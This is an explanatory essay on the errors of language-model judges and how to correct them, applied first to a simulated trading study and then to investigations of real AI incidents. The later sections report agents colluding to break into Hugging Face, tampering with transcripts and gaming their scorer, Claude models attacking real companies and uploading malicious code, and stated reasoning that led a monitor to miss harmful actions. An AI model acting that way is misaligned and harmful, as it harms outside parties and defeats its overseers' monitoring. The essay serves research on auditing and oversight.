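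Drifting categories would be a serious problem for research on bubbles. If one study derives a category called "chasing the price" and another derives "ignoring fundamentals", nobody can tell whether momentum was more common in the first. A fixed list allows that comparison, provided the definitions and the judge stay the same. Researchers could combine the two approaches well by looking for new mechanisms in half of the simulated markets, writing definitions for the useful ones, and then applying the fixed list to the other half. Adding "other reason" to the list, with a required quotation, would help them notice mechanisms the list still leaves out.

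### A redesigned entry

The following entry for resale speculation avoids most of these problems. The judge receives one note at a time, along with the average dividend, the interest rate and the buy-back price. It does not receive the current price, recent returns, the round number, the model's name or the other note. The entry asks:

*Does the writer intend to buy or keep shares because a later buyer will pay more for them? First copy every passage that bears on this question, or write "none". Then choose one label. If several labels fit, choose the one highest in the table.*

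| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted explicitly | The note gives a later sale at a higher price as a reason to buy or keep shares | "Buy at 18 and sell to later buyers at 20." |
| Adopted tentatively | The note implies this reason or hedges it | "Price is still rising. Buy now, sell by round 15." |
| Reported or rejected | The note mentions this reason only as something others do or as a mistake to avoid | "Others are buying to resell. Stay out." |
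| Unclear | The note may refer to resale, but the writer's intention is impossible to tell | "Resale at 20?" |
| Absent | The note does not mention this reason; a plan to sell is not enough | "Sell two shares at 18." |

*A lesson that recommends buying to resell again counts as adopted.*

The labels follow Rodrigues's distinction between asserting and attributing a claim, with a separate label for silence. Because the labels aren't numbers that can be averaged, researchers would report the proportion of notes with each one. They can add the price afterwards to find out how often traders adopted this reasoning when the share cost more than 14. They would need a separate entry to record whether those traders knew the share was overpriced.

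This design takes forty calls to the judge per trader per round, because it scores twenty mechanisms in two notes separately. That comes to about 2.7 million calls for the nearly 69,000 observations in the trading study. It would be sensible to reserve this design for the few mechanisms that support the main conclusions, or to use it on a random sample.

The entry also needs testing before anyone relies on it. On the edited versions of the invented note, the judge should return "adopted explicitly" after the reordering, "adopted tentatively" after the hedge and "absent" after the change of reason. The fourth edit, to the price, no longer applies because the judge doesn't see the price. Two people should also label a sample of real notes with the same entry, since it may still be hard to tell an explicit reason from an implied one.

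## How scoring errors alter a study's conclusions

Even a well-tested entry will produce some wrong labels. If the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in bubble rounds and other rounds, the study will understate any real difference between them. If it makes more mistakes in bubble rounds, the study may report a difference that doesn't exist.

### Equal and unequal errors

Jain and colleagues corrected a single rate by treating it as the sum of correct and false detections, but a comparison involves two rates. If the judge has the same error rates in both groups, subtracting one reported rate from the other gives

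q₁ − q₂ = (p₁ − p₂) × (Se + Sp − 1)

where q is the reported rate, p the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the factor Se + Sp − 1 is 0.85, so a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as 17. For a very lenient judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, it would appear as about 4. The gap still points in the right direction, and where there is no true gap the judge reports none.

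Suppose the true rate is 20% both inside and outside bubbles, but the judge's specificity is 0.95 outside them and 0.85 inside, perhaps because its input includes the price.

| | Other rounds | Bubble rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% | 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% |
| False detections | 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% | 0.80 × 0.15 = 12% |
| Reported rate | 22% | 30% |

The judge's scores differ by 0.08 even though the traders wrote about resale equally often. Ouyang and Sui found twenty differences in the insights, and seventeen of them are smaller than 0.08 in absolute value. The other three are in resale speculation, momentum and statistical testing.

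This example illustrates a risk and does not estimate the audit's error. Ouyang and Sui do not report their judge's sensitivity or specificity. Their scores also run from 0 to 1, so a false "hint" scored at 0.5 would count half as much as a false detection does here. The largest differences are much harder to produce through false detections alone. For resale speculation, false detections would have to rise from 5% to about 32% of the notes that lack it to produce the whole 0.213 difference.

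Researchers who know the judge's sensitivity and specificity can recover the true rate with Jain and colleagues' correction formula. It gives (0.22 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 = 20% for the other rounds and (0.30 + 0.85 − 1)/0.75 = 20% for the bubble rounds. These results are correct only because each calculation uses the specificity for its own period. If the researchers had measured specificity on an even mixture of notes and used the average of 0.90 for both periods, they would have calculated 15% and 25%, widening the false gap from 8 points to 10.

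Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Based on the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates increased this false deficit to 33.0 points (95% confidence interval 19.4 to 49.3).

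The factor Se + Sp − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which means that the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates removed the confident wrong conclusion, but the correction divides by this factor, and dividing by such a small number widened the interval to between −63.5 and +52.8 points.

Unequal errors can be hard to notice. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) had models label short texts about people, some of whom shared a name with a celebrity. When the text did not mention the person's job, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often for the celebrity's name than for an invented one. It never gave the celebrity's occupation when the text stated a different job. Almost all the unsupported labels were true of the celebrity, so checking them against outside facts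 would not have exposed the errors.

Errors don't always differ so clearly between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether a model's labels disagreed more often with human annotators from some demographic groups than from others. None of the 21 tests, across three datasets, was significant after correction for multiple testing. In one dataset, though, the disagreement rate was 38% for one ethnic group and 23–30% for the others, a gap large enough to matter if it is real.

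### How often the conclusions change

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often scoring errors lead to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than another. For example, a researcher might test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues ran each test once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and treated the human result as correct.

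| Error | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | No significant difference | Significant difference |
| Missed effect | Significant difference | No significant difference |
| Reversed effect | Significant difference | Significant difference in the opposite direction |

Between 31% and 50% of conclusions were wrong, depending on the model. This figure averages two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference and one for hypotheses where they did. GPT-4o, the best model, produced false positives for 26% of the first kind. For the second kind, it missed 32% of effects and reversed 4%, so its average error rate was (26 + 36)/2, or 31%. The smallest models reached 50%, hardly better than the 53% from assigning labels at random.

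Using statistical significance as the criterion makes some trivial changes count as errors. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model labels give 0.051, this counts as a missed effect even though the estimates may be almost identical. Error rates rose steeply near the 0.05 threshold, to nearly 70% in some cases, but they remained substantial far from it, and some highly significant results were false positives. Estimated effect sizes were also unreliable, off by 41% on average even when the GPT-4o labels correctly showed a significant effect.

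High accuracy only partly protected against wrong conclusions. In one task, a model and prompt with an F1 score of 93% still led to them half the time. Researchers could also change the result, intentionally or not, through their choice of model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. When an audit reports only one judge and one prompt, as the trading study does, readers can't tell how much its results depend on that choice.

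These models date from the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but a follow-up, *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026), suggests that this may not be enough. It simulates a drug study in which an annotator reads 10,000 patient records for a side effect. The drug's true effect is a regression coefficient of 1.0.

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
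|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more cases among treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more cases among untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate annotators gave worse estimates because their errors depended on treatment. A researcher could not choose between these two on accuracy, yet one makes the drug look much safer than the other does.

Yang and Wang then reanalysed two published studies with labels from different language models. In the first, a literacy programme appeared to improve children's writing by an effect size of 0.44 when human graders scored the essays. Scores from eight models all showed an improvement, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not give the estimate closest to 0.44. In the second study, about Russian state television, some models' labels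 reproduced the finding that broadcasts tended to credit officials with good economic news, while other models' labels suggested that broadcasts tended to blame them for bad news. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a similar danger for researchers who switch models partway through a project, since different models can err in different directions.

### Correcting the scores with a coded sample

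If people code a random sample of the notes, researchers can use it to correct the judge without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The simplest method is called prediction-powered inference. It takes the judge's average over all N notes and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels in the n coded notes:

corrected rate = (1/N) Σ ŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)

Here ŷ is the judge's label and y is the human label. In the worked case, the judge's rate in a random sample of bubble notes would be about 10 points above the human rate, so the corrected rate is 30% − 10% = 20%. In other rounds, the judge's rate would be about 2 points above the human rate, which gives 22% − 2% = 20%. The same subtraction works for scores between 0 and 1, as long as the human coders use the same scale.

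The correction makes the results less precise because it is estimated from a small sample. The table shows the expected results for the worked case with 30,000 notes from each period, of which people code 500. These results assume that the notes are independent and the human labels are correct.

| Method | Expected gap | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 8.0 points | ±0.7 |
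| 500 human labels per period, no judge | 0 | ±5.0 |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula, separate for each period | 0 | ±4.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | ±3.9 |

The uncorrected judge gives a wrong estimate with a very narrow margin of error. Prediction-powered inference gives the right answer, but its margin is more than five times as wide. People could get about the same precision without the judge by coding 820 notes per period, so the 60,000 machine labels save them from coding roughly 320 notes per period. Reducing the margin to ±2 points would take about 2,100 coded notes per period.

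A few hundred coded notes would be enough to confirm the two largest differences in the trading audit. Confirming the many differences of 0.02 or less would take thousands, which would be hard to justify for effects so small.

A judge can also be too inaccurate to help. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared using human labels alone with using the sensitivity and specificity formula. When the task was to predict which chatbot reply people preferred, none of seven judges gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. On an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini did. A refinement called PPI++ handles poor judges better by reducing the weight of their labels towards zero as the labels become less informative. In Fiedler's biology case, PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma as more accurate but put its advantage at 14.9 points, when the true figure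 was 4.8.

Lee and colleagues still prefer the older formula when the human-coded notes come from a different population. If the coders work on notes from an earlier experiment in which resale speculation was more common, the average difference between human and judge labels will be wrong for the new notes. The older formula remains valid as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both experiments. That assumption may not hold between bubble rounds and other rounds, so it is safer to draw a fresh sample of notes from each.

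Design-based supervised learning allows researchers to code some notes more often than others, for example those the judge has flagged, provided they set the probabilities themselves. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, give the formula that replaces each label:

ỹ = ĝ + (r/π) × (y − ĝ)

Here ĝ is a prediction of the human label, based on the judge's label and other information about the note, r is 1 if a person coded the note and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that a person would code it. Suppose ĝ is 0.3 and π is 10%. An uncoded note keeps the value 0.3. If a person codes the note, its value becomes 0.3 + 10 × 0.7 = 7.3 if they find the mechanism and 0.3 − 10 × 0.3 = −2.7 if they don't.

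These values are correct on average, even though some fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The expected value is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 7.3 = 1 for a note that contains the mechanism and 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 2.7 = 0 for a note without it. This holds even if the prediction is poor, because the researchers know the exact probability that a note is coded. A poor prediction only makes the values more variable. Ouyang and Sui could use these values in their existing regression in place of the judge's scores and keep the baselines for traders, rounds and simulations.

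Both methods treat the human labels as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the second method to cases where ordinary coders make mistakes and an expert reviews only some of their labels. It applies the correction twice, first using the expert's labels to correct the coders' labels, then using those corrected labels to correct the judge's. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10–17% compared with using the expert's labels alone. No version of the correction will help if the expert also misunderstands the mechanism.

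Studies disagree on whether these corrections are worth using. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues compared them with human labels alone on four datasets, measuring how close each method's regression coefficients came to those from a fully human-coded dataset. On average, both corrections came closer than human labels alone, and design-based supervised learning came closest. But it did worse than human labels alone on one dataset, for reasons they could not identify, and the corrections were unstable with fewer than 200 human labels.

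Baumann and colleagues tested 21 combinations of remedies, with less favorable results. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%. Adding model labels without a correction raised it to 30% or more. Design-based supervised learning and a related method brought the rate back down, but they increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected combination. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, about 20% of conclusions were still wrong, but any method that used a model did worse on average. Choosing the model that agreed best with the human labels improved results by about 4 percentage points, and changing the prompt made little difference.

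Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. A corrected estimate can be closer to the truth and still have an interval wide enough to include zero, which Baumann and colleagues count as a missed effect. This is a real drawback, but researchers should often accept it, because a wide interval is the right result when the evidence is too weak to distinguish a small difference from none.

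### Forty comparisons in shared markets

Ouyang and Sui make forty comparisons, testing twenty mechanisms in each of two kinds of notes. If none of the mechanisms really differed between bubble and other rounds, and the tests were independent, about two would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The probability of at least one such false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. A result would then need a p-value below 0.00125, or a t-value of at least about 3.23 in absolute value instead of the usual 1.96.

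This changes little. Of the forty differences, 34 pass the usual threshold and 31 pass the stricter one.

Dependence among the traders is a more serious problem. Whether a round counts as a bubble depends on the market price, which is the same for all 20 or 24 traders in a market. They also see the same price history, and in many markets they all run on the same language model. If something other than the bubble leads one trader to write about momentum in round 9, the others may well do the same. Twenty similar notes then provide much less evidence than twenty independent ones.

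For m traders whose scores have a correlation of ρ within a round, the variance of the estimated difference is larger by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 traders and a correlation of only 0.05, the variance is multiplied by 1.95, so the standard error is 40% larger than for independent notes. The usual solution is to cluster the standard errors, which means calculating them to allow for correlation within each group. Ouyang and Sui do this in their other regressions, by trader or by simulation. For the bubble comparison, they mention the separate baselines but not clustering. The baselines do not remove a shock that affects one market in one round.

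The trading regressions include 68,739 observations, one per trader per round, while the price regressions include only 3,211, one per market per round. That is about 21 trader observations for each market observation. In a rough worst case, the traders in each market and round would provide no more information than a single trader, and the t-values would be too large by a factor of about 4.6. The t-value for resale speculation in the insights would then fall from 27.7 to about 6.0. Only six of the forty differences would still pass the Bonferroni threshold: resale speculation and momentum in both notes, statistical testing in the insights, and narrative tone in the plans.

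This calculation is probably too harsh, because it assumes the traders' notes are more similar than they are. But it also treats successive rounds of the same market as independent, which is too generous because a high price often lasts for several rounds. Clustering by simulation would deal with both problems, and Ouyang and Sui already have the data to do it.

Adjustments such as the Bonferroni correction would not deal with errors by the judge, because a false difference can also have a large t-value. In the worked case, the true gap is zero, but the judge's errors produce a false gap of 0.08. With 30,000 independent notes in each period, this false gap has a standard error of about 0.0036 and a t-value of 22, which would easily pass the Bonferroni threshold. With 300,000 notes in each period, the t-value would be about 71.

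## Use in investigations of real incidents

Ouyang and Sui decided in advance what their traders would write down and could rerun the market whenever they wanted. Investigators of a real incident have to work with whatever the agents left behind, often with no comparison group and little time.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, an independent AI evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found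 in more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts contain each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

### More text than anyone could read

Many of the transcripts run to millions of words or word fragments, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. The researchers read many messages and transcript excerpts themselves, but an analysis agent had usually selected the excerpts. The researchers call the agents "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

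The researchers searched all the transcripts for each of twelve behaviours, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol went through each transcript in sections, listed the most relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote up its conclusions. This method works well for finding examples, but its frequency estimates are unreliable because they depend heavily on how a behaviour is defined. For example, at least 20% of agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts under a strict definition. Earlier estimates were around 50%, using looser criteria that also covered some other ways of cheating the automated scorer.

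The results also depended on which transcripts the researchers had. OpenAI first provided about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When an analysis agent tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to their authors, it found only 3 of the authors in this set. OpenAI later found 6 there, so the agent had missed half of them. OpenAI then provided a much fuller set, in which the researchers identified a likely author for 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages.

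Even the fuller set of transcripts covers only agents that used the message board, although OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. More than 90% of the agents already established on the board when the attack began joined the attack, leaving few non-participants for comparison. A pattern in the attackers' reasoning could also be equally common among agents that never found the board. Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The researchers found only small, obvious alterations but could not rule out others.

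### Sorting the messages

Wijk and colleagues classified the messages in two ways. They first sorted the 1.2 million entries on the board by type, using text rules that mostly matched the opening word. For example, an entry that opened with "ASK" counted as a question. The rules categorised about 93% of entries, but most of these were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. The rules categorised only 46% of the 152,428 entries outside identified files, although the researchers suspect that most of the rest were file fragments too.

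Identifying a message's purpose required more context, so GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the most important messages that agents wrote or read in each section of a transcript and explained them using the surrounding text. An analysis agent listed 56 kinds of work, starting from the researchers' rough notes. A related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned each message to one of them. The researchers then grouped the 56 kinds into broader categories.

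Terra was very unreliable at distinguishing messages about tampering with transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer directly, so the researchers merged the two categories to avoid "false precision". This was sensible, and *Engineering Simplicity* did much the same with its auction labels. But the distinction matters in an investigation, because an agent that tampers with its transcript may mislead everyone who reads it later. The researchers had to study transcript tampering through a separate search. They report no comparison between Terra's labels and a human reader's, so the reliability of the remaining categories is unknown.

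### Why the agents joined

To study motive, analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour, and could give each agent more than one tag.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
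| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of the task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The average agent received nearly four tags. An analysis agent also chose a main motive for each agent. It chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of them and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues consider these two motives hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's transcript in order to learn about the scorer. They did not have time to inspect the tags carefully. The finding that most of these agents wanted information about the scorer is probably correct, because a great many tags would have to be wrong to overturn it. The order of the less common motives is much less certain, and agents that joined at other times may have had different reasons.

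The researchers also had evidence from behaviour, because some agents ran tests that could make them fail their own task so that others could learn from the result. This is better evidence of a wish to help than a statement about altruism, but some of these agents sacrificed little because they expected the scorer to fail them anyway. One reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero".

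The researchers could have learned more from an experiment, such as telling an agent that Hugging Face held no information about the scorer and checking whether it still joined the attack. But they could not run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

### A judge that was involved

GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis, was also the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying to them, but they are not confident they would have detected a lie. They also worry that reading the transcripts could have made the idea of colluding with other agents more salient to it.

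The researchers found clearer evidence that the analysis agents read the attacking agents' behaviour sympathetically. One attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about in this way, so the report may understate how deceptive the agents were.

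The trading audit has a milder version of this problem, because its judge and some of its traders come from the same company. Models from different companies can differ greatly in how strictly they judge an agent, so having another company's model reread a random sample of the transcripts would have been useful.

Readers of the report have less direct access to the evidence than the researchers did, because OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and the researchers paraphrased the rest. In some investigations, even the investigators may see only another model's summary of the reasoning. If the summary leaves out a doubt or a hedge, a judge may score it differently from the original, and nobody can detect the error without the original text.

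### Reviewing what the judge flags

Human review is much easier when a judge flags only a few cases. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK government's AI Security Institute used 297 scenarios to test whether Claude models working as research agents would sabotage such research. Language-model judges and people assessed the results together. The judges flagged some cases of sabotage in tests where nothing had prompted it, but human reviewers attributed all of these to judge error.

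Such false alarms are expected when the behaviour is rare or absent. A judge with a specificity of 99% would flag about three of 297 innocent runs, which would look like a sabotage rate of 1%. People can remove these errors by reviewing the flagged runs, but they also have to read a sample of the unflagged runs to find sabotage the judge missed.

AISI also found that all the models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked, so they might behave differently outside a test. Real incidents provide evidence of how agents behave when the consequences are real, but investigators have to work out whether the agent knew they were real.

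### Replaying an incident with a changed fact

AISI had to consider this after one of its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026, in which it ran a challenge 122 times with internet access. Its *Incident Report* reports that automated scans and expert readers found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent's reasoning described the site hosting the project as "genuinely real", but the agent apparently concluded that the developers were part of the test. AISI could not be certain what the agent had believed.

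If that belief explains the attack, the agent should attack less often when it knows the target is a real outsider. Investigators can test this by replaying the scenario many times and telling the agent in some replays that the target is a real, unrelated person. If the attack rate stayed the same, that would be good evidence against mistaken belief as the main explanation, unless the agent doubted what it was told.

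Anthropic ran replays of this kind for its September 2026 assessment of four other incidents. In each, a Claude model taking part in a cybersecurity exercise reached the real internet because of a configuration error, then accessed real systems without permission. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. In its reasoning, it called the company's website real but treated it as part of the exercise. Anthropic returned to points in the transcript, added one piece of information and let the model continue.

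| Information added | Replays with any action against the company's site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note to the model that access is prohibited | 0% |

These results support the model's stated reasoning, because its behaviour depended much more on permission than on whether the company was real. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a note prohibiting access gives an order as well as information, and the model may simply have obeyed the order.

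Replays gave less support to Claude Mythos 5's stated reasoning. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that its internet access was simulated. Anthropic replayed one decision point with added signs that the system was real. The model acknowledged that the system might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11% without the signs, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. When Anthropic instead added a line stating that the system was on the public internet, the model never tried to upload the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. A replay's result can therefore depend on how explicitly the investigator states the changed fact.

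Replays can also show whether a recorded decision was typical. In a third incident, an internal research model recognised a real company and stopped its attack, which looks like responsible behaviour in the transcript. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

One drawback is that a replay usually starts partway through a transcript, after the model has spent a long time on its plan. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The model may therefore persist in a replay partly because of its own previous text, and might behave differently if it learned the same fact at the beginning.

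### How Anthropic identified biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation, acknowledging that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). It had reported milder forms of both before.

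The most direct evidence of bias comes from a test in which Anthropic took the results that Mythos 5 had received from its actions and showed them one at a time, without context, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original transcript, the model clearly drew that conclusion for only about 1% of them, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

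This gap probably overstates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model commented only when it chose to. The original had also read instructions saying it had no internet access. That gave it good reason to doubt any single sign that its environment was real, but much less reason as the signs accumulated. A fairer comparison would give the copies the instructions and all the results up to a given point, but leave out the original model's reasoning.

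Anthropic also paused the transcript and questioned the model. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told they were private and in 13% otherwise, so its answers were not a stable report of its beliefs. A tool that translates a model's activations into words gave some indication that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model called it simulated. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's output can include made-up details.

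Language-model judges produced many of these percentages, and Anthropic's researchers could not check every label. The researchers are more confident in differences between conditions than in absolute rates. This is reasonable if the judge makes the same errors in each condition, but evidence added to a transcript could affect the judge as well as the model.

The label "biased reasoning" also covers different kinds of behaviour. When Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for it, 42% of the flagged episodes involved the model reasoning that the tests would not check something. Only 0.5% involved the claim that the situation was not real, which was the central problem in the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic is unsure how closely the milder forms in training relate to the severe one, so their frequency is a poor guide to the risk of another such incident.

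### Reasoning that persuades the judge

Stated reasoning can also mislead a judge that is looking for harmful actions. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, based on Claude Opus 4.8, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

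Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect for the internal research model. The monitor caught that incident only because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning, and it flagged nothing when given only the actions. An auditor could run the judge with and without the reasoning, then have a person read the cases where the results differ.
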